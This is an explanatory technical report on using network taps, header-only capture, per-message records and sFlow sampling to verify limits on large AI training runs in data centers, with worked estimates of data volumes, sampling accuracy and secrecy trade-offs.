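# Capture volumes and on-site traffic summaries for verifying limits on large AI training

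## What a network monitor in an AI data center is meant to show

Network monitoring is a proposed way to check whether a data center operator keeps to an agreed limit on training AI models. Training a large model occupies thousands of accelerators (chips that run AI computation, such as GPUs and TPUs) for weeks or months, and those chips must exchange data over a network. A tap, a device that copies the traffic on a link without altering it, could therefore give an outsider evidence of what the chips are doing without access to the chips. A complete copy would be impractical to keep, since in a large facility it would fill petabytes of storage or more every hour. It would also contain the operator's most valuable secrets. For these reasons, there is interest in reducing the copy on site so that it can be stored and shared without exposing too much.

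### What an agreement would need checked

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) focuses on two kinds of violation: unauthorized data centers, and unauthorized training runs inside known data centers. A training run is the long computation that sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Its size is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications it takes. As of 2024, training the most powerful models had taken about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A monitor on a known data center's network can help detect only unauthorized training runs there, not undeclared data centers elsewhere.

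In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) divide the check on training into stages. Inspectors locate the AI chips, rule out facilities too weak to support a large training run, and verify that none of the remaining facilities hosts one. Network evidence is used in the last stage. Scher and Thiergart also warn that inspectors could rule out facilities wrongly, because several sites with around 5,000 chips each could train a model together, and a party that meant to cheat would have good reason to split its run this way.

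How much a network monitor must show depends on the rule it is used to verify. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) distinguishes agreements that allow only inference (running finished models to answer requests), and so prohibit any sizeable training, from agreements that allow training up to some number of FLOP. Lui thinks the second kind is arguably more technically demanding, and the difference is large for network evidence. Traffic can show that chips are cooperating, but estimating how many operations they performed from the bytes they exchanged requires assumptions about the model and how the operator divided up the work.

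In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the party that tries to demonstrate its compliance the prover, and the party that judges the evidence the verifier. For a network monitor, the prover is the data-center operator and the verifier might be a rival government or an international inspectorate. In a treaty between two AI powers, each state would play both roles. The prover and verifier would distrust each other, with some reason. The prover has to worry that monitoring is a cover for espionage, and the verifier has to worry that the prover has doctored the data.

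### One training step on four servers

A network moves data in packets, which in an AI cluster hold at most a few thousand bytes each. Each packet starts with a header of some tens of bytes, which gives its source, destination and other delivery details. The rest is the payload, the data being sent. Many Ethernet clusters use a protocol called RoCEv2, which carries data directly from one server's memory to another's in payloads of up to 4,096 bytes.

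Suppose four servers, A to D, are training a small language model with one billion weights arranged in 20 layers. The example is invented and its figures are calculated; a frontier model is far larger. In one training step, the servers process 32 passages of text, each 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Each server holds a full copy of the model and processes eight of the passages. It then computes a gradient, which contains a number for every weight giving the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's errors on those eight passages. At four bytes per number, the gradient takes up 4 GB.

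The four gradients differ because the passages differ, so the copies would become different if each server updated its copy from its own gradient. To prevent this, the servers add up their gradients and share the sum, an operation called all-reduce. In the common ring version, each server cuts its gradient into four pieces of 1 GB. A sends a piece to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, and each receiver adds what arrives to its own numbers. After three rounds, every server holds one finished piece of the total, and three more rounds send the finished pieces to every server. Each server sends six pieces, or 6 GB, so the four send 24 GB in total, in nearly six million packets. All four then apply the same update and start on the next step.

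This division of labor, with the same model on every server and different text, is data parallelism. A model too big for one server needs another way of splitting the work. Pipeline parallelism gives each server a consecutive block of layers, and tensor parallelism gives each server a slice of every layer. The same step then produces quite different traffic:

| Method | What each server holds | What crosses the network in one step | Total sent by the four servers |
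|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The whole model, a quarter of the text | Gradients, in one all-reduce | 24 GB |
| Pipeline parallelism | Five of the 20 layers | Intermediate results, passed forward from server to server, and their gradients, passed back | 1.6 GB |
| Tensor parallelism | A quarter of every layer | Partial results, in four all-reduces per layer | 129 GB |

The last two rows assume two bytes for each intermediate number. Large runs usually combine all three methods. Because tensor parallelism needs so much bandwidth, operators normally confine it to a pod and use the other two methods between pods. A pod is a group of accelerators with faster connections to each other than to the rest of the cluster. The traffic a tap can capture therefore depends heavily on where it is installed.

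Network engineers group packets into flows. A flow is all the packets that share a key, usually the source, destination, protocol and port number (in RoCEv2, the number of the queue pair, the two endpoints of a memory transfer). The all-reduce in the example makes four large flows: A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. If a monitor summarizes traffic in one-second windows and the step fits inside one window, it could replace 24 GB of packets with four lines, each giving a flow's key, about 6 GB, about 1.5 million packets, and a start and end time. These lines omit the gradients but still show the ring. Each later step in the run produces nearly the same four lines.

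All of this is east-west traffic, which stays between machines inside the data center. North-south traffic passes between the data center and the outside world, including users' prompts, the model's answers, incoming training data and outgoing copies of finished weights. It is usually much smaller in volume. A token needs no more than about four bytes, so a server that generates 10,000 tokens a second sends at most about 40 kB of text a second, compared with the 6 GB that each server in the example sends in a single step.

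Scher and Thiergart propose using that gap to restrict training physically. In their example, a pod of 128 chips has fast internal links but very little bandwidth to anything outside, enough for a chatbot's tokens but not for gradients. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but not access to the operator's code. Inside a pod, training and inference traffic differ much less, because a model too large for one server needs tensor or pipeline parallelism for both. An all-reduce alone therefore doesn't prove that training is taking place.

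Standard data parallelism requires servers to exchange gradients at every step, but researchers have developed methods that let distant groups of chips synchronize less often. One of Harack and colleagues' deliberately pessimistic assumptions is that training spread over several data centers will soon lose little efficiency. If they are right, some of the evidence will appear on the north-south links instead of the east-west ones, and small sites will need monitoring as well as large ones.

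### Where taps stand among the proposals

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of taps as a verification tool. It describes six largely independent layers of verification for activities that use thousands of AI chips over several months. One layer uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices (network taps and analog sensors such as power meters), and three depend on people (whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence work). In the tap layer, devices that both sides have vetted would intercept the data exchanged between chips, and that data would then be checked for discrepancies with the work the prover has declared.

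Baker and colleagues want to use network taps to show that a cluster ran only the claimed workload. This requires analyzing the content of the traffic, including the programs loaded onto the chips, and they list the method for doing so as an open research problem. The operator would also have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the key. To copy everything that passes between chips, engineers would have to redesign or modify proprietary components, some of which come in the same package as the chip. Taps placed further away are easier to install but cover less of the communication. Baker and colleagues suggest that these might supplement a different check, in which the verifier re-runs parts of the declared work. Small margins of error might also require a tap for every chip, or millions in all.

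A traffic summary is meant to show only whether large-scale training took place, and it often doesn't need the payload to do so. Encryption is then less of an obstacle, because it usually leaves addresses, packet sizes and times readable. The closest equivalent in the policy literature is probably the interconnect bandwidth monitor in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Operators could add this device to existing chips, and it would remotely attest to its measurements of communication patterns over time. The board notes that such a monitor cannot attest to anything internal to the computation.

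*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, proposes a design that leaves the inside of the cluster alone. It places a "Secure Gateway Device" on the north-south uplink, which carries all traffic between the clusters and the outside world. Guarding one uplink is much easier than guarding thousands of internal links, but the device could miss a large training run within one building because the run's gradients never reach the uplink.

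### What exists in late 2026

Network monitors are not in use to verify limits on AI training. No agreement known to be in force in early December 2026 requires a monitor on a data center's network, and news reports mention no pilot of one. The nearest American arrangement is the voluntary accord that technology companies signed at the White House on September 29. It provides for independent auditors to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion*. The signatories have since promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a Russian state outlet's report of a White House statement. None of these commitments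 limits the amount of training.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with four independent assessors, who will receive access to model checkpoints, source code and researchers, among other things. This is a pilot of verification by people, at one company and with its consent.

The United States and China have less in place. In mid-November their planned mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents was not yet working, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). Trump and Xi agreed that month that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement records the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human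 control of military SI*.

Research is more active. In August, Perrigo (2026) reported in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* on a small group of engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. American and Chinese researchers have begun to write about the subject together. One joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and that workable arrangements need more research and testing.

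Estimates of how long verification will take to develop differ a good deal. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-center computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. The experts behind the UN board's brief disagreed on whether hardware-based verification between states is even feasible. Some expected production at scale in two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it impossible. The delay matters because a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, and verification tools would let them turn back on, as David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*.

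### Two tests for a summary

From here on, "summary" means anything smaller than the full packet record, such as headers without payloads, one packet in every thousand, or a daily byte total.

A summary passes the evidence test if a verifier can still tell from it that a large training run took place. It passes the secrecy test if nobody can use it to recover the model's weights, the training data, users' prompts, or design secrets such as the model's size and structure. (Whether the verifier can believe the summary is a separate matter. One ingredient there is the hash commitment, a short cryptographic digest that binds its maker to data without showing the data.)

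The full record easily provides enough evidence of a training run, but it keeps almost nothing secret. Anyone who had the starting weights, the training settings and the summed gradients of every step could repeat each update and end up with the finished model. A daily byte total reveals very little, but a busy storage system could produce the same total as a training run.

The four flow records from the example fall somewhere in between. They show the ring and its regular repetition and contain no gradients, text or weights, but they do include the figure of 6 GB per server. A verifier who knows that a four-server ring sends each gradient 1.5 times can divide 6 GB by 1.5 to get 4 GB of gradients. At four bytes per weight, that means the model has one billion weights, a number operators often keep secret.

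## How much data full capture and header-only capture produce

In the four-server example, one training step moved 24 GB. A single 400 Gb/s port in a current AI cluster can carry that much in half a second. At full speed, the port carries 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) a second, or 180 TB an hour, in each direction.

Large clusters commonly give every accelerator its own port, so the totals grow quickly. A thousand ports at 400 Gb/s can carry 180 petabytes (PB; 1 PB is 1,000 terabytes) an hour in each direction. A hundred thousand ports at 800 Gb/s can carry 36 exabytes (EB; 1 EB is 1,000 PB). Recording both directions would double these volumes.

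Hardware on sale in 2026 reaches these speeds. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* lists 800 Gb/s per GPU for the network cards in NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra racks. NVIDIA describes the next generation, Vera Rubin, as in full production. Rubin doubles the speed to 1.6 Tb/s per GPU, so 100,000 Rubin GPUs could send 72 EB an hour.

The links inside a rack are faster still. NVIDIA connects the 72 GPUs of a Rubin rack with its own technology, NVLink, which gives each GPU 3.6 TB/s counting both directions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. That is nine times the capacity of the same GPU's network connection. NVIDIA gives a total of 260 TB/s for the whole rack, so a complete copy of the traffic inside it could reach about 940 PB an hour.

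### How busy the links really are

All of these figures assume that links always run at full speed, and they don't. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) reports traffic measurements from a Japanese cluster with 800 GPUs, which uses RoCEv2 over 400 Gb/s ports. In two representative jobs, the highest one-minute average on any port was 22.6 GB/s in one job and 18.9 GB/s in the other, counting both directions. That is about a fifth of the port's 100 GB/s capacity.

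At 22.6 percent utilization, the thousand-port total falls from 180 PB an hour to about 41 PB, and the 100,000-port total from 36 EB to about 8 EB. This correction is rough because it comes from two jobs on one medium-sized cluster. The average over a whole job was presumably lower than in the busiest minute, and a run that depends more on the network could be well above 22.6 percent.

A one-minute average also hides variation within the minute. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026), a study of network design for AI data centers, describes language-model training traffic as bursty, with different transfers staggered in time. Konishi and colleagues found that communication took 16 percent of each step when training a benchmark model on 256 GPUs, and 19 percent on 512. Idle time between bursts reduces the storage a monitor needs, but the tap must still keep up with a port at full speed during each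 burst.

The measurements also confirm that much of the traffic stays inside the servers. When the network port reached 22.6 GB/s, the GPUs in that server were exchanging an average of 502 GB/s each over NVLink, about 22 times as much. In the other job, the ratio was about six.

Duplicate packets require a correction in the opposite direction. If every link has a tap, a packet that crosses four links between two servers appears four times in the record, so a verifier has to either count at one level of the network or remove the duplicates.

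### Why the edge is easier than the inside

In the research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (last updated April 2026), Cankaya estimates the traffic of a pod with 256 NVIDIA H100 GPUs in 32 servers. For the links to other pods, Cankaya multiplies eight switches by 64 ports by 400 Gb/s to get 204.8 Tb/s, or about 92 PB an hour. This figure is the links' capacity in both directions combined, and it assumes that the operator has bought enough switches for every GPU to reach other pods at full speed.

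The north-south estimate is for a pod that only answers users' requests. It uses the throughput that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published for its own service, about 14,800 output tokens a second from each eight-GPU server. If 26 of the 32 servers write answers while the other six process prompts, the pod produces about 385,000 tokens a second. A service that streams its answers may send each token separately, with formatting text that brings it to about 250 bytes. The pod would then send 96 MB/s, or 0.77 Gb/s, almost all of it formatting text. Incoming prompts add less than 2 MB/s.

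Storage traffic falls in between. The pod has 128 storage ports of 200 Gb/s each, and Cankaya assumes they run at about 6 percent of capacity on average, based on DeepSeek's figures for its own file system. Individual links still come close to full speed at times. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training its Llama 3 models, reports that saving copies of a model during training saturated the storage network for short periods.

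| Traffic of one 256-GPU pod | Rate | What the rate represents | Full capture in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-south, serving text | 0.77 Gb/s | Estimated traffic at full load | 0.35 TB |
| Storage | 1.5 Tb/s | 6 percent of port capacity | 690 TB |
| To and from other pods | 204.8 Tb/s | Full port capacity, both directions | 92 PB |

The last row is about 266,000 times the first, but this overstates the gap because the last row is a capacity and the first is an estimate of traffic. If the links between pods ran at about a fifth of capacity, the ratio would be closer to 60,000.

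*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* puts the price of a 28 TB hard drive at about €500 in early 2026. At 92 PB an hour, traffic on the links between pods would fill about 3,300 of these drives an hour, costing some €1.6 million. Cankaya infers a price of about $12 million for the pod, so the drives would cost more than the pod within a working day, or in about a day and a half if the links ran at a fifth of capacity. The pod's north-south traffic would take more than three days to fill one drive.

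The difference arises because the edge carries mostly text, while the links between accelerators carry the intermediate numbers of the computation. The edge can also tolerate more delay. Generating a token takes roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds, so users won't notice if a tap at the edge holds packets briefly to inspect them. In a training run, accelerators wait for one another's data, so any delay on the links between them leaves expensive chips idle.

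Cankaya estimates that a site with 200,000 GPUs has about 600 Gb/s of north-south traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates 40 GB/s, or 320 Gb/s, for 100,000 GPUs. A year of traffic at that rate is 1,260 PB, which would fit on about €22.5 million of drives, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. The two estimates agree closely per GPU, but this is weak confirmation because Cankaya is the lead author of both, and both use DeepSeek's throughput and assume one token per packet.

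Both estimates also leave out most of the non-text traffic that crosses the edge. In Cankaya's test, an image generator produced about 300 times as much data per GPU-hour as a language model, or perhaps five times as much if the text's wrappers are counted. Other traffic is harder to estimate, and the research note gives its figure as a minimum. To allow for this, the note multiplies the edge traffic by 100, to 60 Tb/s, and estimates that the hardware to read and hash all of it would cost only about $885,000. That is about 0.01 percent of the price of Colossus 1, xAI's data center with 200,000 GPUs.

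This margin covers the taps but not the storage. At 60 Tb/s, storing a year of traffic would take roughly €4 billion of drives. Full capture at the edge is therefore plausible if the unmeasured traffic is modest. If it isn't, the verifier could still keep hashes of everything, but the prover would have to store the original data or be able to recreate it.

Hashing doesn't help in the same way inside the cluster, because a hash is useful only if the prover can later produce exactly the data that went into it. Storing all the east-west traffic would cost too much, and recomputing it may not reproduce every bit, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different runs. Cankaya therefore proposes recording a random 0.01 percent of the traffic between pods, about 20 Gb/s for this cluster.

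The links with the most traffic are also the hardest to tap. On optical fiber, a splitter can divert a small share of the light without any electronics, but racks like Rubin's use copper for their internal links. A copper tap must either receive and resend the signal or be part of the switch. Cankaya expects either approach to need the manufacturers' cooperation and at least a year of lead time before production. A monitor could avoid the problem by tapping only the links between pods, but Google's pods can exceed 9,000 chips, and an entire frontier training run could take place inside one without sending anything across those links.

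### What is left when only headers are kept

A tap can discard the payload of each packet and keep the headers. In RoCEv2, these headers come partly from ordinary internet traffic and partly from InfiniBand, a separate networking standard that is common in supercomputers. The Linux kernel's *ib_pack.h* (2004), a file of definitions for network drivers, gives most of the sizes. A packet that writes data into another server's memory looks like this:

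| Part of the packet | Bytes | What it tells |
|---|---|---|
| Ethernet header | 14 | Which two devices are at the ends of this link |
| IPv4 header | 20 | The sending and receiving addresses and the packet's length |
| UDP header | 8 | That this is RoCEv2 (destination port 4791), and a source port that influences the path |
| Base transport header | 12 | The type of operation, the receiving queue pair and the packet's sequence number |
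| RDMA extended transport header | 16, on the first packet of a write | The memory address to write to, a key that permits the write, and the length of the whole message |
| Payload | Up to 4,096 | The data |
| Checksum | 4 | Whether the packet arrived intact |

Every packet has the first four headers, which add up to 54 bytes. A 64-byte record has room for them and an 8-byte timestamp. Some networks add a 4-byte tag to the Ethernet header, which brings the total to 66 bytes. The tap would then have to shorten the timestamp or leave out a field to stay within 64.

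The size of a header-only capture depends on the number of packets. A reply to Dimitropoulos (2020) in the Linux mailing list thread *RoCE v2 packet size* quotes the InfiniBand rule that every packet of a message except the last must be full. A full packet carrying 4,096 bytes of data takes up about 4,178 bytes on the link, including headers, checksums and the short gap that Ethernet leaves between packets. A 400 Gb/s port can therefore send about 12 million full packets a second. At 64 bytes per packet, the capture grows by about 770 MB a second, or 2.8 TB an hour.

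Header-only capture produces about 1/65 as much data as full capture, but on the 256-GPU pod's links to other pods it would still produce up to 1.4 PB an hour. For 100,000 ports at 800 Gb/s, it would produce about 550 PB an hour in each direction.

The saving from header-only capture also depends on the maximum packet size, which the operator sets on the Ethernet port. According to slides from the Linux networking conference Netdev, this setting determines the maximum payload in RoCE. With the traditional Ethernet limit of 1,500 bytes, the payload drops to 1,024 bytes, so the port sends nearly four times as many packets for the same work and the header record grows to about 10 TB an hour. At the edge, where a packet may hold a single wrapped token, header-only capture saves even less, because 64 bytes is a quarter of a 250-byte packet.

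InfiniBand packets have smaller headers than RoCEv2 packets. NVIDIA's *RDMA over Converged Ethernet* explains that RoCEv2 replaces InfiniBand's global routing header with IP and UDP headers. That global header is 40 bytes long, but InfiniBand packets normally need it only to travel between separate networks. Within one network, they carry an 8-byte local routing header and the same 12-byte base transport header that RoCEv2 uses. Those 20 bytes and a timestamp fit in a 32-byte record, so header-only capture on a 400 Gb/s port produces about 1.4 TB an hour. The local header identifies machines only by short numbers that the network's management software assigns. A verifier would need the table that matches those numbers to machines, and the prover runs the software that makes it.

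Most of the useful detail is in the base transport header. A reply in *RoCEv2 specification*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, lists the header's main fields as the operation code, a partition key, the destination queue pair and the packet sequence number. The operation code distinguishes a write from a read or an acknowledgment, and shows whether a packet is the first, a middle one or the last of its message. The queue pair separates transfers between the same two addresses, though the header gives only the receiver's queue pair number.

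Sequence numbers increase by one with each packet, so they also let a verifier check whether the record is complete. If packets 1,001 to 1,040 of a queue pair are missing, the tap failed to record them, the packets took another path, or someone removed them. The number has 24 bits and returns to zero after about 16.8 million packets. If one queue pair used all of a 400 Gb/s port, this would happen every 1.4 seconds, so the verifier would also need the timestamps.

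Headers matter more if the verifier also wants hashes. Operators don't normally keep packet headers, so a hash over whole packets can't be checked later unless someone has stored the headers. Cankaya says the tap can hash only the payloads, or the verifier can store the headers, which roughly triples the verifier's storage. That is consistent with adding a 64-byte header record to a 32-byte hash, which is a common size.

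### One record for each message

Since the operation code marks where messages begin and end, a tap can write one record per message instead of one per packet. When the first packet arrives, the tap opens an entry with the two addresses, the queue pair and the time. It then counts the packets that follow. When the last one arrives, it adds the total bytes and the finishing time, and writes out the entry. This takes more work than copying headers, because the tap has to keep an open entry in memory for every queue pair that is mid-message.

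The first packet of a write contains the write's length in its extended header. According to the Netdev slides, the simpler send operation has only the base transport header, so the tap has to work out a send's length by counting. A tap that copied only the first 64 bytes of every packet would have to do the same for writes, because the extended header begins at byte 55 and the length field at its end would be cut off.

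A 1 MB message takes 245 packets. At full speed, a 400 Gb/s port carries about 49,000 such messages a second, so recording 64 bytes per message produces about 11 GB an hour. In the four-server example, header capture would reduce the 24 GB from one training step to about 375 MB, and message records would reduce it to about 1.5 MB.

| Record kept for one hour | One 400 Gb/s port, one way | Links from a 256-GPU pod to others, both ways | 100,000 ports at 800 Gb/s, one way |
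|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 180 TB | 92 PB | 36 EB |
| 64 bytes per packet | 2.8 TB | 1.4 PB | 550 PB |
| 64 bytes per 1 MB message | 11 GB | 5.8 TB | 2.3 PB |

These figures are all for links at full speed. Message records for an hour of the pod's traffic to other pods take up about a fifth of one hard drive.

The 1 MB figure is an assumption, and the real size depends on the software that manages the transfers. Messages of 64 KB would produce about 170 GB an hour per port, and messages that fit in a single packet would save nothing compared with header capture. The prover controls this software, so it could try to overwhelm the recorder by cutting every transfer into tiny messages. That would be conspicuous and slow the cluster down, but the verifier should probably still agree on a minimum message size in advance or let the tap merge small messages.

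Ordinary engineering choices also split transfers into pieces. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a cluster of 24,000 GPUs in which Meta's software created 16 flows between two GPUs instead of one, to spread the traffic over more paths. The headers would show 16 queue pairs or port numbers where the training program made only one transfer. A verifier would have to add the pieces together to get the size of the transfer, but the total bytes between the two addresses would stay the same.

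Message records reveal more than their size suggests, because the shape of the model often determines the length of a transfer. Unlike flow records, they also list every transfer separately.

### What encryption and packet spraying take away

How much of this stays readable under encryption depends on where in the network the operator applies it. If the software encrypts the data before handing it to the network card, every header stays readable. IPsec, a standard for encrypting internet traffic, encrypts everything after the IP header. A tap can then still record the addresses, size and time of each packet, but not the operation code, queue pair or sequence number. Without those, anyone reading the record could only guess from pauses in the traffic where one message ends and the next begins.

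MACsec, a standard that encrypts each Ethernet link separately, also hides the IP header and leaves visible only the Ethernet addresses of the two devices at the ends of the link. These addresses still identify the sending server on its own link, but between two switches they show only that the switches are exchanging data. The Netdev slides describe Linux support for RoCE over both standards with hardware encryption, so an operator could adopt either one.

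According to Cankaya's research note, most frontier computing runs on unencrypted internal networks, and Google, Amazon, AMD and others don't encrypt the links between their chips. NVIDIA is moving toward encrypting its links. Operators that do encrypt usually hold the keys and could hand them over after a session ends. The exception is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that can hide the keys even from the operator.

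Packet spraying causes a different problem because it spreads the packets of a single message over many paths. Switches normally send all packets with the same header fields along the same path, and a sender can vary the UDP source port to put different flows on different paths. In a network with eight top-level switches, such as the one Konishi and colleagues describe, a tap on the links to one of those switches would capture about an eighth of the packets in each sprayed message that crosses that level, and would often miss both the first and last packets.

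Header capture still works in this case, because each packet carries its queue pair and sequence number, and a verifier who collects the records from all eight switches can put them back in order. Message records can't be made at any one of those taps. They need a tap on the server's own link, which every packet of the message crosses. Cankaya expects the links one level higher, between the two layers of switches in a pod, to be the lowest practical place for taps in most data centers. The links below them often use copper, or a type of fiber that leaves too little light for a splitter.

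## Sampled packets and flow records: sFlow and IPFIX

Most data-center switches already include tools for making compact traffic records. The main two are sFlow, which copies the headers of a few randomly chosen packets, and IPFIX, which exports flow records. Both produce far less data than header-only capture, but their byte counts are usually estimates.

### How sFlow picks and sends its samples

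IPng's *VPP with sFlow*, a network engineer's account of adding sFlow to a software switch, describes how packet samples get from the switch chip to a collector, a server that does the analysis for the whole network. The chip picks one packet in N and copies the first part of it, typically 128 bytes, to the agent, a small program on the switch. The chip also records the port the packet arrived on and, after routing it, the port it left by. The agent packs one or more samples into a message and sends it to the collector, which can serve thousands of agents.

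The switch keeps no table of flows and no memory of earlier packets, so sFlow needs little from it.

Random selection is important for training traffic because the traffic is so regular. Suppose a sampler took one packet at the start of every second, and each training step lasted exactly one second. Every sample would fall at the same point in the step, and the record might contain only all-reduce packets, or none at all. Zseby, Molina and colleagues (2009) warn in *Sampling and Filtering Techniques for IP Packet Selection*, an internet standard, that any regular scheme risks this bias and that random selection removes it. Arista's switches sample at random intervals for this reason, according to the *sFlow* chapter of its manual.

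The agent also reads the switch hardware's counters for each port, which count every byte and packet in each direction, without sampling. The default interval between readings is 20 seconds in IPng's software and 2 seconds on Arista's switches.

The 128-byte copy usually includes some payload, which may be confidential. Most RoCEv2 packets have 54 bytes of headers, so the other 74 bytes of the sample are payload, enough for 18 numbers from a gradient. If N is 20,000, sampling exposes about one payload byte in 1.1 million. At the edge, where a packet may hold part of a conversation, a sample could include a user's text. The operator can shorten the copy to 64 bytes, another common setting, which leaves 10 bytes of payload.

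sFlow also has a record format with no payload at all. Slides from a USENIX conference for engineers who run large online services list its fields: packet length, protocol, addresses, port numbers and two sets of flags. That format also omits the base transport header, so a verifier who chose it would lose the queue pair and the sequence number.

### How accurate the estimates are

Suppose a flow sends *m* packets through a port that samples one packet in N. Each packet has a 1/N chance of selection, so the expected number of samples is *m*/N. Reversing this gives the estimate:

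estimated packets = N × *c*, where *c* is the number of samples from the flow

Phaal and Panchen's *Packet Sampling Basics* estimates bytes by multiplying the estimated packet count by the average size of the sampled packets. This step adds very little error for large transfers in a training run, because almost all their packets are full. Byte estimates for web traffic are less certain because its packets vary in size.

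The error comes from chance in the number of samples. That number follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *m* tosses of a coin that lands on heads once in N tosses. Its variance is *m*/N × (1 − 1/N), which is practically *m*/N when N is large, and therefore close to *c*. The standard deviation is then about √*c*, or 1/√*c* as a fraction of the count. With more than a few dozen samples, the distribution is close to a normal curve, and 95 percent of results fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the true value. This gives a simple rule:

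error at 95% confidence ≈ 196/√*c* percent

Halving the error takes four times as many samples. In Phaal and Panchen's examples, nine samples give an error of 65 percent, 36 give 33 percent, and 1,000 give about 6 percent.

An accuracy of 5 percent takes (196/5)², or about 1,540 samples. If a port samples one packet in 20,000, it must send 30.8 million packets to produce that many. A 400 Gb/s port sends about 12 million full-size packets a second, so it reaches that accuracy after 2.6 seconds at full speed.

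In the four-server example, A sends B about 1.5 million packets in each training step. Sampling one packet in 20,000 gives about 73 samples per step and an error of 23 percent, which is too large an error for calculating the size of the model. But if each step takes a second, an hour of training gives about 264,000 samples, and the error on the hour's total drops to 0.4 percent.

The formula doesn't include the total traffic on the port. Phaal and Panchen point out that sampling 0.25 percent of 400 packets a second is as accurate as sampling 0.0025 percent of 40,000 packets a second. Operators can therefore sample a smaller fraction of packets on faster ports without losing accuracy.

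Because the margin holds with only 95 percent confidence, a verifier checking 100,000 ports should expect about 5,000 estimates to fall outside it in any window by chance, even if the prover is honest. Doubling the margin to 392/√*c* percent would reduce this to about nine, but getting a 5 percent margin would then take four times as many samples.

### Sampling rates and the data they produce

Vendors usually set N according to port speed. The defaults in NVIDIA's *Monitoring System Statistics and Network Traffic with sFlow* are one packet in 400,000 at 400 Gb/s and one in 800,000 at 800 Gb/s, so N equals the speed in megabits per second. Celestica, another switch maker, follows the same rule up to 100 Gb/s in its *SFLOW interface sampling-rate* documentation. Under this rule, a port running at capacity with full-size packets produces about 30 samples a second, whatever its speed.

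Arista's switches sample one packet in 1,048,576 by default and normally allow rates up to one in 16,384. To sample more often, an administrator has to add the word "dangerous" to the command, because the agent may drop samples when too many arrive. Some Arista switches have separate chips that process samples without burdening the main processor.

Some operators sample more densely. The internet company Cloudflare advises its customers to sample one packet in 2,000 to 4,000 on busy routers, and warns in *Recommended sampling rate* that accuracy may start to suffer when they sample less than one in 5,000. A 2015 paper by Roy and colleagues reports that Facebook (now Meta) sampled one in 30,000 across its data centers.

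The table applies these rates to a 400 Gb/s port sending full-size packets at full speed. It assumes each sample takes about 200 bytes, including the 128-byte copy and the details the switch adds.

| One packet in | Where the rate comes from | Samples a second | Time to reach 5% accuracy | Data exported in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Cloudflare's warning level | 2,400 | 0.6 seconds | 1.7 GB |
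| 16,384 | Arista's normal limit | 730 | 2.1 seconds | 530 MB |
| 20,000 | The worked example | 600 | 2.6 seconds | 430 MB |
| 30,000 | Facebook in 2015 | 400 | 3.9 seconds | 290 MB |
| 400,000 | NVIDIA's default | 30 | 51 seconds | 22 MB |
| 1,048,576 | Arista's default | 11 | 2 minutes 15 seconds | 8 MB |

Header-only capture of the same port produces 2.8 TB an hour, about 6,400 times as much as sampling one packet in 20,000.

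Slides by Arista (2026) describe a realistic cluster design that connects up to 8,192 GPUs, with two layers of switches and two 400 Gb/s ports per GPU. If all 16,384 ports ran at full speed, header-only capture of what the GPUs send would produce 45 PB an hour. Sampling one packet in 20,000 would produce about 7 TB an hour, and sampling at NVIDIA's default rate would produce about 350 GB. A single 28 TB hard drive could hold four hours of samples at one in 20,000, or more than three days at NVIDIA's default rate.

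These totals assume that only the switch ports facing the servers take samples. If all three switches on a packet's path sampled independently, the volume could triple, and the verifier would have to correct for duplicates, as it would with taps on every link.

Zseby and colleagues describe hash-based selection, in which each switch computes a hash of parts of the packet that stay the same along its path and selects the packet if the result falls within an agreed range. All the switches then pick the same packets, so the collector can match the copies, remove duplicates and trace the route. The hash has to include something that differs from packet to packet, such as RoCEv2's sequence number, or the switches would select either all of a flow or none of it. A prover who knew the function could design packets that it never selects, so Zseby and colleagues suggest adding a secret value to the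 input.

### What exact counters add

Port counters have no sampling error and take up almost no space. A reading of about 200 bytes every 2 seconds comes to 360 KB an hour. However, they don't show where the traffic went. InMon, which maintains sFlow, notes that counters leave out addresses, protocols and port numbers. A counter on server A's port would show that 6 GB left in each step of the example, but not that B received it.

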